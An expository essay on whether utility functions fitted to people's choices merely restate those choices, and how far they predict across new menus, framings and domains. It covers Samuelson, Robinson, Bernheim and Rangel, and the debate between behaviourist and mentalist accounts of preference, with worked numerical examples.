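# Inferring Utility from Choices: The Circularity Problem and Prediction Across Contexts

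## Fitting a utility function to choices, and the charge of circularity

A utility function assigns each option a number, so that an observer can describe a person as choosing the option with the highest number. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so economists and decision theorists look for a function that gives the highest numbers to the options someone chose, then use it to explain those choices or predict others. The circularity objection is that a function built this way only restates the choices used to build it. Economists have raised this objection against their own theory since at least the 1930s. It matters to anyone who uses fitted preferences to forecast what people will do under a new tax or insurance plan.

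### Ordinal utility, expected utility and a small fit

Suppose Ann takes coffee when a café offers coffee and tea, and tea when it offers tea and water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 for coffee, tea and water describe her choices. So do 100, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. This is called ordinal utility, and under it the claim that Ann likes coffee "twice as much" as tea has no meaning. Her revealed preference is the ranking inferred from what she took when something else was available.

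Modeling choices between gambles requires more than a ranking of outcomes. In expected utility theory, a person chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter, but the zero point and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

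Say Ann values a coin toss for $100 or nothing at $40. She would take $41 for certain over the toss, and the toss over $39. The toss pays $50 on average, so she gives up $10 to be rid of the risk. If utility rose in a straight line with money, she would value the toss at the full $50. A curve that flattens as the sums grow can reproduce her $40. One common choice is u(x) = xᵃ, where x is the amount of money and a is the number to fit. For Ann to be indifferent between $40 and the toss, the two must have equal expected utility:

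40ᵃ = ½ · 100ᵃ + ½ · 0ᵃ

The last term is zero, so 0.4ᵃ = 0.5 and a is about 0.76. The utility of $40 is then about 16.3, which is half the utility of $100, about 32.6.

The risk-aversion coefficient measures how sharply such a curve bends, and so how much the person would pay to avoid risk. For this family of curves, the usual measure is −x·u″(x)/u′(x), which equals 1 − a, or about 0.24 for Ann. A coefficient of 0 means a straight line and no aversion to risk. With a coefficient of 0.5, Ann would have valued the same toss at only $25.

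Ann has put a price on a coin toss, but she has said nothing about how much good a dollar does her. Her answer therefore doesn't support an older reading of the bend, which Quiggin (2002) sets out. On that reading, a utility curve that flattens means that an extra dollar does a poor person more good than a rich one, which leads easily to an argument for a more equal distribution of wealth.

### How the circle runs

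Suppose we explain Ann's choice of A over B by saying that A had more utility for her. The explanation is circular if our only evidence for that utility is the choice itself.

If she had chosen B, the same two answers would have worked with the letters swapped. The explanation of the coin toss has the same problem. The economist says Ann values the toss at $40 because her coefficient is 0.24, but the only evidence for 0.24 is the $40. If she had said $25, the economist would have set the coefficient at 0.5 and offered the same explanation with equal confidence.

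The charge of circularity contains two complaints that need different answers. The first is that the only evidence for the claim about utility is the choice it is supposed to explain. This is less damaging than it sounds. Astronomers infer a planet's mass from the orbits of its moons and then use the mass to explain those orbits. The inference would be pointless only if the mass had no further use, and astronomers can also use it to predict the path of the next probe to fly past.

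The other complaint is about meaning. If "A has more utility for her" just means that she chooses A over B, then the explanation is the same as what it explains. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of a diner who orders the vegetarian dish. On this reading, saying that the diner ordered it out of a preference for vegetarian food amounts to saying that the diner chose it because the diner chose it, and no event causes itself. Further predictions do not answer this complaint on its own terms, since a summary of past choices can predict future ones well without causing them. Philosophers have replied by disputing what a preference is.

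An early exchange shows how the two complaints get mixed up. The American economist Irving Fisher had written that "each man acts as he desires". A critic, Sweezy, called this circular because action implies desire, and we learn about desires only through action. Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, answered in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that desires and ends distinguish human action from the motion of stones, so we can say that desire motivates all action and still deduce particular desires from what people do. This defends Fisher's sentence by making it true of every possible action, so it doesn't help anyone predict what Ann will do tomorrow.

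### From Samuelson to Robinson and back

The circularity objection gained force when economists stopped treating utility as a feeling. Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that utility meant pleasure and pain in the theory of the 1870s. Whatever that theory's faults, a feeling is distinct from a purchase and could in principle cause it. The ordinal theorists of the 1930s and 1940s still assumed that people maximise utility, but they no longer treated it as a feeling or as having a measurable size. They also stopped comparing one person's utility with another's to judge welfare.

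In a 1938 paper on consumer behaviour, Paul Samuelson, then a graduate student at Harvard, pointed out on the opening page that once economists had discredited utility as a psychological concept, it could no longer serve as "an explanation of human behaviour in other than a circular sense". Samuelson then turned the criticism on the ordinal theory that had replaced the old one. That theory assumed that the more of one good people have, the less of another they will give up to get still more of it. Economists no longer accepted introspection as evidence, so the remaining reason to believe this assumption was that it led to plausible patterns of demand. But the assumption was meant to explain those patterns, so the justification for the shape of indifference curves was circular too.

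Samuelson's remedy was to start from consistency between choices. Someone who takes A when B is available takes B only when A is unavailable. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger condition of this kind yields everything that ordinal utility theory implies about demand, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Beck notes that a programme meant to rid economics of utility ended up supplying the tools for deriving utility functions from choices.

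Scholars disagree about how far Samuelson ever wanted to abandon utility. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, examined Samuelson's work from 1936 to 1940 and concluded that he advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938, and that the usual picture of him as a young behaviourist is therefore misleading. If Moscati is right, one could accept that the circularity objection has force and still use utility functions.

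The best-known version of the charge came later, from the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson in 1962: "Utility is a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". Robinson complained that economists define utility as whatever makes people want goods, and then treat the wanting as proof of utility. No pattern of choices could contradict such a definition. The criticism is fair against utility as a hidden quality in goods, but weaker against the theory as Houthakker had left it twelve years earlier, because that theory rules out some patterns of choice. A shopper who takes A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, with both on offer each day and nothing else different, violates its consistency condition.

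In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson defended talk of maximising with a comparison from physics. A ball rolls down Galileo's inclined plane as if to minimise a mathematical quantity. This description is useful for formulating "predictable uniformities of nature", though no physicist thinks the ball is trying to do anything. With this defence, Samuelson gives up the claim that utility explains a choice in the way a motive does. Talk of maximising is then justified only by its predictions, which must be about choices that are not already in the data.

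### What would break the circle

Ann's café numbers already contain such a prediction. They rank coffee above water, although nobody has watched her choose between the two. If she takes the water, the numbers were wrong, and saying that she chose it does not make them right. Her money curve also implies that she will value a one-in-four chance of $100 at $16, which would be wrong if she said $25.

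B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel turned this into a general account of what economists do with utility functions. In a 2008 passage that Beck quotes, they describe the task as extending a person's "choice correspondence" from the menus with data to all the others. A choice correspondence is the rule that lists what the person would choose from each menu. The economist picks a family of utility functions u(x; θ) that covers every option, where θ stands for one or more adjustable numbers, and estimates θ from the observed choices. For each unobserved menu, the economist then predicts that the person would choose the option with the highest fitted utility. In Ann's case, the family was xᵃ, the data were one answer, and the estimate of a was 0.76.

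Bernheim and Rangel (2008) say in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that a preference representation "simply recapitulates" the choices behind it, but they claim that utility helps economists organise what they know and predict choices "where direct observations are absent". On this account, the charge of circularity holds for the choices used to fit the function, but how well the function predicts other choices is an open question.

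That depends heavily on the choice of family. The curve 1 − e^(−bx), with b at about 0.0082, also gives $40 for Ann's coin toss. The two curves nearly agree when the stakes are similar. For the one-in-four chance of $100, xᵃ gives $16 and the new curve gives $18. But for a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing, xᵃ gives $400 and the new curve gives $84. Since Ann's answer fits both curves, justifying one family over the other takes either more choices or some reason to think that people decide in roughly that way. Dekel and Lipman, two decision theorists who take useful prediction to be a main goal of economic theory, allow for such reasons. They separate a model's "story" from its predictions and hold that the story need not be literally true, though confidence in it may lead economists to trust the predictions more.

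A family of utility functions can also be so flexible that it predicts nothing. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, considers a person who picks the first of two objects in one situation and the second in another, with both available each time. No function of the objects alone fits these choices. If utility can depend on the whole situation, including the menu and its presentation, the inconsistency disappears because the person never faces the same options twice. But then choices in one situation cannot be used to predict choices in another. A fitted function avoids circularity only if its family rules out some choices that the person could have made.

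### New contexts and standards of success

The weakest test uses held-out choices, which are choices of the same kind and from the same context that the analyst leaves out of the fitting. If Ann answers fifty questions about gambles, the analyst can fit the function to forty of her answers and test it on the other ten. Success answers the simple version of the circularity objection, because the function could have failed to predict those ten. It does not show that the function would be useful in other contexts. Showing that requires a test of transfer, in which the analyst fits the function in one context and uses it to predict choices in another.

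Bernheim and Rangel write a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is what they call an ancillary condition, such as the timing of the choice, the presentation of the options or the presence of a default. A utility function defined on options alone predicts what the person will choose when X changes. It also predicts that the choice will stay the same when only d changes, a strong prediction that often fails. Changes in the area of life, the policy in force and the people involved also matter in practice.

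| New context | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New menu | The options on offer | After pricing a coin toss for $100, Ann prices a one-in-four chance of it |
| New way of asking | Wording, order, timing or default, with the options held fixed | Ann picks from a list of sure sums instead of naming a price |
| New domain | The area of life | Ann chooses the deductible on her home insurance |
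| New policy | The rules, prices or taxes that people face | The government subsidises insurance premiums |
| New people | The choosers | An insurer applies Ann's coefficient to her neighbours |

Real forecasts usually involve several of these rows. For example, a new subsidy changes what is on offer, and it may also change what people believe about the risk. Such forecasts therefore need a structural model that separates preferences from beliefs, prices and constraints, so that the analyst can change one part and hold the rest fixed.

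People also mean different things when they say that a preference "carries over". They may mean stability of level, where each person has the same value in both contexts, or stability of rank, where people stay in the same order. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have risk-aversion coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 when they bet on coin tosses, and of 1, 2 and 3 when they buy insurance. Each coefficient is five times higher for insurance, but Ann is still the least cautious and Carla the most. An insurer could use the coin tosses to guess which of them will want the most cover, but would misjudge how much each would pay for it.

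Neither kind of stability guarantees that a fitted utility function will predict better than a simple rule, which is what most users want. If nine customers in ten take the lowest deductible whatever happens, the rule "everyone takes the lowest deductible" is right nine times in ten, and a fitted utility function has to be right more often than that to be worth using. It may fail this test even when everyone's coefficient is stable, and it may pass when the levels shift in a way the analyst can allow for.

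Views about what a fitted function is vary with these standards. Many economists hold that a preference is just a pattern in choices. According to Beck, most philosophers of economics have rejected that view, often because they take preferences to be mental states that cause choices. Others set the question aside and ask only whether the function predicts. Some sceptics accept that test and say that fitted functions have failed it, as Daniel Friedman and colleagues did for attitudes to risk in *Risky Curves* (2014). Their disputes depend on whether any choices could count against utility maximisation, what makes two options the same option, how much choices leave undetermined, and whether preferences fitted in one context hold in another.

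## The view that a preference is a pattern in choices

On the behavioural view of preference, "Ann prefers coffee to tea" is shorthand for what Ann would choose in certain circumstances. It doesn't report a feeling or name anything inside her that causes her to choose coffee. Leading economics textbooks teach this view, and Clarke defends a careful version of it in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*.

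In Clarke's definition, Eve weakly prefers lobster to steak if, in some circumstance, she would choose lobster when steak is also on the menu. "Weakly" means she may be indifferent between them. Suppose she would take lobster from any menu that has it, and steak from any menu that has steak but no lobster. The ranking lobster, steak, salad then gives her choice from all four menus that offer two or more of these dishes. Ten dishes make 1,013 such menus, and a single ranked list still covers them all. Like Ann's café numbers, the ranking also covers menus Eve has never faced.

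Clarke doesn't deny that people have preferences in the everyday sense. An economist can write "Eve maximises her preferences" and mean only that her choices follow a certain pattern, just as a mapmaker can use a blue line to stand for a motorway without implying that motorways are blue lines.

### Why the charge of circularity misfires

The economist Ken Binmore, a firm defender of the behavioural view, calls it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to think that someone chooses b over a because b has more utility. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2023) quotes a 2009 passage in which Binmore says that the economist gives b the larger utility number because the person chooses b.

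If Binmore is right, the critics are correct that "Ann chose coffee because it had more utility for her" explains nothing, but that claim is not part of the theory. The utility function is meant to summarise choices and predict choices from new menus.

An example of Clarke's shows what that job involves. Researchers offer a man called Conor pairs of bundles over a year, each with x cans of Coke and y cans of Pepsi, and find that he always takes the bundle with the higher value of

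⅔ ln(x) + ⅓ ln(y)

So Conor takes six Cokes and two Pepsis over four of each. Another subject, Rose, puts a weight of ¼ on Coke and ¾ on Pepsi, so she takes four of each instead. A single number, the weight on Coke, summarises each person's year of choices.

If Conor has $30 to spend and both drinks are $1 a can, by this formula he buys 20 Cokes and 10 Pepsis. If the price of Coke doubles, he buys 10 of each. Whatever the prices, he spends two thirds of his money on Coke. He buys ten fewer Cokes because the price doubled. The ⅔ describes how much difference the price makes and is not a competing cause. According to Clarke, one of the central aims of economics is to describe how prices, incomes and taxes affect choices.

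A model can serve this aim while being wrong about the person's mind. Clarke imagines Adam, who would much rather rent films than own kitchenware but sometimes buys kitchenware compulsively. A model that assumes he has a steady taste for kitchenware misdescribes his desires but may still predict his monthly spending fairly accurately. This defence is good as long as the compulsion lasts. If Adam gets treatment, the model will fail, and the economist could not have foreseen the failure from the model itself.

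### One number for a hundred purchases

Some defenders still want to say that preferences explain choices. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that the charge of circularity depends on an account of explanation that the revealed preference theorist should reject. The alternative is the unificationist account, which Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed for science in general. On this account, we explain a fact by showing that it follows from a pattern that also covers many other facts. The number that fits the rest of Conor's purchases would then explain his 20 Cokes too.

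Suppose Conor makes a hundred purchases at various prices and budgets, and the weight of ⅔ fits them all. Dora also makes a hundred purchases, but with no visible pattern. At the same prices, she spends $3 of her $30 on Coke one week and $24 the next. The formula fits each of her purchases too, because any split of the money corresponds to some weight, such as 0.1 for the first week and 0.8 for the second. But a list of a hundred weights is no shorter than her receipts and doesn't predict what she will buy next week.

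"Dora maximises her utility" is true every week but does not unify her purchases, so an account of unification has to count adjustable numbers as well as formulas. Kitcher's account does this by requiring stringent patterns, which many conceivable cases would fail to fit. If Dora's weight were 0.8 all summer and 0.2 all winter, two numbers would cover the hundred purchases and could be used to explain them. By the same standard, the exponent of 0.76 that fits Ann's price for a coin toss explains nothing yet, because it is one number fitted to one answer.

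This is a real answer to the circularity objection because it distinguishes Conor's case from Dora's, which the usual version of the objection doesn't do. But unification alone may not be enough for explanation. One rule about falling barometers can cover a hundred storms, but barometers don't explain storms. The natural reply is that a theory of air pressure unifies more, since it covers both the storms and the barometers. That reply is a problem for anyone who wants to leave psychology out, because a psychological theory that covered both Conor's purchases and what he says about cola would explain his purchases better by Vredenburgh's own standard.

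### Reasons for leaving psychology out

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is the best-known modern defence of keeping economics separate from psychology and brain science. A reviewer for Econlib (2006) thought its best parts rested on the sensible point that two fields cannot contradict each other if they study different things. If an economic model is only about choices, then a finding that people rarely choose what they most desire does not refute it, provided that it gets the choices right.

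Another advantage of this view is that it is general. Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that people choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or long deliberation. Psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If preference is a pattern in choices, the same mathematics applies to any creature that responds consistently to what it believes or registers about its options, and economists don't have to wait for psychologists to settle their disputes.

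Economists also have far more data on choices than on states of mind. If a preference is a pattern in choices, they need one less step to get from the data to the preference. In a 1948 passage that Clarke quotes, Samuelson hoped that revealed preference would give the whole theory of the consumer "operationally meaningful foundations".

Clarke rejects the further claim that only choices can count as evidence. The claim belongs to a package of positivist doctrines, and Clarke calls Gul and Pesendorfer champions of nearly the whole package. Suppose a person's skin response to a sip of Coke predicts the person's weight on Coke. Researchers could then estimate the weights of a thousand people without putting each of them through a year of choices. The model would still be only about choices, but the evidence for it would be biological. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that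 standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because parts of the theory have content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

Beck replies that most of these advantages are available to the other side too. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects, and leave open what it is made of. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) treats preferences as real in the way that electrons are, and Beck uses this position to show that one can believe in mental preferences without knowing how the brain produces them. Functionalism therefore also allows for generality and for neutrality between psychological theories. Beck says the value of the shorter route from data to preference depends on whether the resulting preference can explain and predict what economists want it to.

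Beck is right about this. The advantages are good reasons to avoid detailed psychology, but they don't favour a pattern in choices over a mental state that the economist leaves unspecified. Clarke's more modest point still holds, that an economist who only wants to describe choices doesn't need to take a side.

### Beliefs in the description of the options

Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. An economist who infers that Sam prefers wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. Critics conclude from such cases that preferences can't be patterns in choices alone, because we can't infer a person's preferences from their choices without knowing what they believe.

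Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts part of this criticism, holding that economists must allow "a limited mentalism" when they describe the options. Beck quotes Thoma's two requirements. The description has to agree with the chooser's beliefs about the option, as long as those beliefs are consistent, and it has to include any feature the chooser perceives that would change the choice. So Sam's choice should be described as "what looked like avocado". And if Ann drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, the description of her drink has to mention the meeting.

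Thoma nevertheless holds that preference is still behavioural, because it is still a matter of choice, though between options described as the chooser sees them. The economist can learn from Ann's beliefs what she thinks is on offer, but not why she wants it. She may take tea before a meeting to steady her nerves, or because a colleague always does. The economist can record the pattern without deciding which motive is hers.

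Beck asks why believing that an option has some feature would change someone's choice. The obvious answer is that one of the person's motives responds to that feature. Other philosophers, such as Roberto Fumagalli, already propose including the features that a person's preferences track. Beck argues that if Thoma's rule picks out exactly the same features, it uses the same information about motives under another name.

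This goes too far. An economist can discover that Ann switches to tea on meeting days by comparing her days, with no view about why she switches. Something in Ann accounts for the switch, but Thoma proposes to leave the causes of choice in a black box, not to deny that they exist. Beck's objection is stronger when the context is new. If nobody has watched Ann before a job interview, the economist has to guess whether it will affect her choice the way a meeting does, and the best guess depends on whether she drinks tea for her nerves or to copy a colleague.

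The philosopher Francesco Guala, whom Beck quotes, objects that a behaviourist who adds beliefs to the circumstances of choice has brought back the kind of psychological concept that behaviourism was meant to remove. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to build the theory from observed choices alone. Thoma never hoped to do that, so the objection does not defeat the limited version.

### Can a pattern in choices be a cause?

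In a 2019 article, Vredenburgh discusses unification and also makes a suggestion about causes, which Beck's main reply addresses. On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Suppose Ann picks coffee over tea, and also picks a ticket that wins a coffee if a coin lands heads over one that wins a tea if it lands heads. Expected utility theory links the two choices, so perhaps the choice of drink causes the choice of ticket.

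To test this, we have to change the drink she picks without changing what normally produces her choices. Suppose someone jogs her hand and it lands on the tea. Whatever inclined her towards coffee is still there, so she will still want the coffee ticket. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever produces them, which isn't itself a choice. If the behaviourist replies that changing a choice always means changing what lies behind it, Beck asks how the view still differs from functionalism. This argument succeeds for single choices.

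Vredenburgh (2023) largely gives up the claim that behavioural preferences cause single choices, and defends them as causes of patterns across many people. The example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups of about equal size live on a grid, and each household follows a rule such as "stay if at least 40 per cent of the neighbours belong to my group, otherwise move to the nearest empty place where they do". The groups separate when the threshold is above a third and end up randomly mixed when it is below that.

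A household may have a threshold of 40 per cent out of hostility or unease, or because it likes mixed areas as long as its own group isn't too small. The pattern on the grid can change with the threshold but not with the motive behind it. Vredenburgh concludes that the threshold, a disposition to behave in a certain way, can explain segregation better than the motives do.

The jogged hand isn't an objection here, because the supposed cause is now a standing rule and not a single act. But Vredenburgh's own examples of how one might change a threshold include implanting a new belief or desire, so Beck's question about functionalism applies again. Vredenburgh answers that functionalism attributes minds to things that seem to have none, and that sometimes behavior is explained mostly by the surroundings. For example, a firm in a competitive market has to seek profit or go under, whatever its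 managers feel. This is convincing for firms, but much less so for a shopper choosing between two colas.

Beck also argues that a mental reading of preference says more than a behavioural one. Suppose we watch Ann only on days without meetings. A function that always ranks coffee above tea fits everything we saw. It is fine as a summary of her actual choices but false as a claim about what goes on inside her, because she would switch to tea before a meeting. But Clarke's definition covers choices Ann would make as well as those she has made, so the function is wrong under that definition too.

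Clarke then has to decide which of these hypothetical choices count. Clarke leaves out far-fetched circumstances, counting a circumstance as near enough if the person's everyday preferences would be the same there as they actually are, and admits that this rules out defining preference wholly in terms of choice. Guala rejects both the behavioural and the mental reading of preferences, and takes them to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes. Anyone who uses Conor's ⅔ to forecast his purchases next year assumes that its causes will stay the same, which a record of his past purchases can't guarantee.

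## The view that a preference is a mental state that causes choices

Most philosophers of economics hold that Ann's preference for coffee is a mental state. On this view, called mentalism, the preference exists before she reaches the counter, helps cause her order, and would still exist if the café were shut. Her order is then evidence of the preference, as a cough is evidence of a cold.

### Sen's critique

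Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) gives one of the best-known arguments against identifying preference with choice. Sen argues that if economists define preference and utility by choice, anyone who chooses consistently appears to maximise their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a political militant.

Sen objects that this approach ignores evidence about people other than their choices, and that it infers too much from the choices themselves, since a person's own welfare may be only one of several considerations behind them. Suppose Ann learns that a government tortures its prisoners, and she gives $50 to a campaign against it. If the news made her ill and giving was a relief, she acted from what Sen calls sympathy. If she felt no worse but gave because she thinks torture is wrong, she acted from commitment, which *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes as choosing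 an outcome that one doesn't subjectively prefer. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, say that Sen's argument depends on separating these motives from narrow self-interest. Ann gives $50 either way, so we can't tell from the payment whether making it left her better off.

Sen complains more broadly that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, sum up what she thinks should be done and describe what she actually does (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

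### Preferences as total evaluations

In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) keeps a single ordering but doesn't expect it to measure welfare. He calls a preference comparative because it ranks one option against another, subjective because it ranks the options as the person understands them, and total because it includes everything that influences the choice except the person's beliefs and the limits on what is possible. If Jill ranks holidays only by how much she would enjoy them, or only by how much they would help her uncle, her ranking is partial. Her total ranking combines everything that matters to her.

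On this account, Ann's commitment is part of her preference for donating, and that preference may have nothing to do with her own good. Hausman gives the example of Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win the Senate even though she rightly believes that a Democratic Senate would be better for her.

Hausman gets this definition from how economists use preferences. Economists assume that people who know their options choose the one they most prefer. That assumption would be false if Ann's ranking left out moral commitments that affected what she did.

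### Preferences as whatever plays the role

Dietrich and List defend mentalism without relying on any particular account of evaluation. They argue that we should believe in whatever must exist for our best scientific theories to be true, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories. For example, the standard theory of particle physics required the Higgs boson long before anyone detected it. Theories of choice require something that represents the world to the chooser and something that motivates them to act. According to functionalism, whatever plays the first role is a belief, and whatever plays the second is a preference.

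Dietrich and List give the example of a cat that walks into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. We can explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If it then sees food in the living room, we can predict that it will go there. Nobody could make that prediction by tracing the cat's nerve cells, so Dietrich and List think that economists need mental states in their theories and don't have to replace them with descriptions of the brain.

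They also separate a theory's evidence from its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. In the same way, an economist could have only choices as evidence and still have a theory about what people want.

This argument is weakest in its comparison with physics. Believing in the Higgs boson was reasonable because the rest of the theory had been so successful. Dietrich and List accept that someone could doubt the theories of choice, but they suspect that few economists would want to defend their behaviourism on those grounds.

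### The argument from belief

The case of Sam, who ate wasabi thinking it was avocado, shows why mentalists separate preferences from choices. If someone now serves Sam real avocado from a tube labelled "wasabi", Sam will probably leave it. This is easy to predict once we know what Sam believes, but hard to predict from the earlier choice alone.

The behaviourist can redescribe the option as "what looked like avocado", as Thoma proposes. Hausman answers with two diners who go to the same pizzeria. One likes it best. The other would rather go to a rival but wrongly believes it is closed. On Thoma's proposal they made different choices, because only one of them took the rival to be available. But an observer sees both do the same thing, and so can't identify their choices from behaviour alone. Much of the appeal of choices as evidence was that anyone could observe them.

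The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds that belief isn't all or nothing. Whether you take an apple that may be made of wax depends on how confident you are that it is wax, and on how bad you think it would be to take a wax one. Suppose Sam's utilities are 1 for avocado, −9 for wasabi and 0 for eating nothing, and p is Sam's confidence that the paste is avocado. Sam eats it if

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−9) > 0

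which means that p has to be above 0.9. Sam eats the paste when 95 per cent sure and leaves it when 80 per cent sure, with exactly the same tastes. A stronger dislike of wasabi could also have made Sam leave it, and telling these two possibilities apart from choices alone is a hard formal problem.

### The argument from causality

Economists regularly treat preferences as causes of choices, which is a problem for behaviourists because no event causes itself. Beck gives the example of game theorists who study social norms by asking whether a norm would survive if people's preferences or beliefs changed.

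A behaviourist may answer that a preference is more than any single choice because it also covers what Ann *would* choose. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction about a choice. To predict that someone would take toast over bran flakes, we have to assume that they already have a disposition to take the toast if they believe both are available. Hausman counts this disposition as a mental preference because it works through a belief. A behaviourist who already accepts beliefs in the description of options could accept the disposition too, but deny that it is a mental preference. Even then, the disposition is distinct from the choice, so it can help cause the choice.

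Preferences also seem to cover outcomes that a person can't choose between. Suppose Ann decides whether to lend Ben her car for a trip they will take together, and Ben then picks the beach or the mountains. Her decision depends on how she ranks the two places and where she expects Ben to drive, but she never chooses between them. Hausman argues that game theory relies on rankings like hers throughout, and that it couldn't define a game if preferences were limited to the options each player can choose among.

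This also helps with the charge of circularity. Hausman argues that economists avoid the circle by deriving preferences among actions from preferences among their consequences and beliefs about how likely those consequences are. We can explain Ann's refusal to lend the car by saying that she hates the beach and expects Ben to go there. Either claim could be false even though she refused.

### Evidence other than the choice

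Treating preferences as mental states answers the complaint that the explanation and the choice mean the same thing, but not the complaint about evidence. If Sam's spoonful is our only reason to think that Sam likes avocado, it makes little difference that the liking is a mental state. We also need evidence other than the spoonful.

The obvious source is what people say and how they react. Dietrich and List quote the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 counted expressions of satisfaction alongside choices as signs of utility. Beck borrows a case from Guala in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and regrets that there will be no fair, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. They make the same choice, but Tony's regret suggests that he would give if his neighbours did. Beck thinks a behaviourist has no simple explanation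 of why regret should matter. A behaviourist could learn from other cases that regretful people often give later, but would need a record of those cases. If we treat regret as a sign of what Tony wants, we can predict that he would give if his neighbours did without needing such a record.

Attention is better evidence about beliefs than about tastes. If an eye tracker records that Sam never looked at the label on the tube, a mistake is more likely, but we still don't know how much Sam likes avocado. Even a long look wouldn't show that Sam likes something, because people also look hard at things they dread.

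Physiology has a similar problem, because a racing pulse can accompany either delight or disgust. Researchers could estimate the weight someone puts on Coke from a skin response only after matching such responses to choices or reports, so they can't use the responses as an independent check on the choices they matched them to. Dietrich and List welcome evidence from the brain to help decide between rival explanations of a choice.

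Choices made in other settings may be the most useful evidence. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) describes a gambler who accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next coin flip will differ from the last few. It is much more plausible that she thinks the other side is "due" than that she likes betting on change, since she presumably values a dollar the same however the coin lands. That belief also helps explain her choices in other settings, which a special taste for changing coins would not. A behaviourist can use those choices too, but the explanation they support is about what she believes.

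All this evidence is noisy, but it can help us tell a preference from a mistake when a clean record of what Sam ate cannot. Suppose we think it equally likely that Sam likes wasabi and that Sam mistook it for avocado. Sam would have eaten the spoonful in either case, so seeing Sam eat it leaves the odds at 50–50. If Sam then says it was a mistake, and we think such reports are right 70 per cent of the time whether or not there was a mistake, the chance of a mistake rises to 70 per cent. If the eye tracker is equally reliable, errs independently of Sam's report and also points to a mistake, the chance rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent.

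This calculation assumes that the two errors are unrelated and that Sam isn't inventing the avocado story out of embarrassment at having eaten wasabi on purpose. What Sam said about wasabi last week would be better evidence, because eating the spoonful can't have influenced it.

### Do people form overall evaluations?

A more serious objection is that the mental state may not exist. Thoma argues that people often choose without forming overall preferences as detailed as decision theory requires. Someone who drinks coffee because it tastes good needn't have compared coffee on a quiet day with tea on a stressful one.

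In a 2018 article, *What Preferences Really Are*, the philosopher Erik Angner rejects Hausman's definition and argues that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of this kind. Angner reads Hausman as committing economists to a theory in which people form their preferences by exhaustively weighing considerations against one another. He adds that the economists who shaped preference theory after the Second World War refused to explain where preferences come from.

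Hausman replies that "evaluation" means only a ranking that influences choices. The ranking may be stable or fleeting, and parts of it may rest on a whim. He uses "total" as the opposite of "partial", so a total ranking can still be careless. A complete and consistent ranking of everything would take an enormous amount of weighing, but Hausman doesn't think that anyone has one. It is an idealisation that works tolerably when there are few options. Hausman accepts that Angner describes some important postwar economists correctly, but he thinks those economists misdescribed their own practice.

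Hausman replies to Thoma that choices are no more detailed than desires. We can spend weeks watching what someone drinks, learn that she switches to tea under stress, and still be surprised when she orders tea for a sore throat. Behaviourists therefore need the same idealisation as mentalists. This seems right to me, but it only shows that the two views share the problem.

Guala argues that committees, animals and robots can have preferences too. In response, Hausman now limits the mental account to human preferences and admits that this makes it less general than a view that identifies preferences with choices.

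Functionalists avoid that limit and don't need people to be aware of their overall evaluations. Beck suggests that Ann's preference could be the whole mechanism that produces her orders, including parts active only on stressful days. But Clarke argues in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics* that functionalist claims reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs, unless functionalists put unwelcome restrictions on what counts as a cognitive variable. If a preference is only whatever turns Ann's circumstances into her orders, a behaviourist can accept it too.

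Beck answers that we still learn something about causes from a preference. When we say that a vase broke because it was fragile, we mean that something in its structure made it easy to break, but we don't say what. Similarly, a utility function that fits hundreds of Ann's choices rules out every mechanism that could have produced only some of them. Beck concedes that this explains little about any single choice, and that a detailed psychological account will always explain it better.

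### Real preferences that don't carry over

Even if a preference is a real mental state, it may be too specific to one situation to predict choices in others. Hausman says that Jack can't simply prefer two scoops of ice cream to one, because his preference depends on whether he has had a large dinner, is on a diet or is wearing an elegant suit. Strictly, Jack's preferences are between complete states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops. A brain scan that measured his preference perfectly tonight could still mislead us about what he would choose tomorrow, when his circumstances may be different.

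Knowing what someone wants can nevertheless help us decide which past choices are relevant. Hausman's example is voting. If Ann voted for P over Q at the last election, and R is now running against S, her old vote is useful only as evidence of what she thinks about the policies and personalities of the new candidates. Without some view about her reasons, we can't connect P with R from her voting record.

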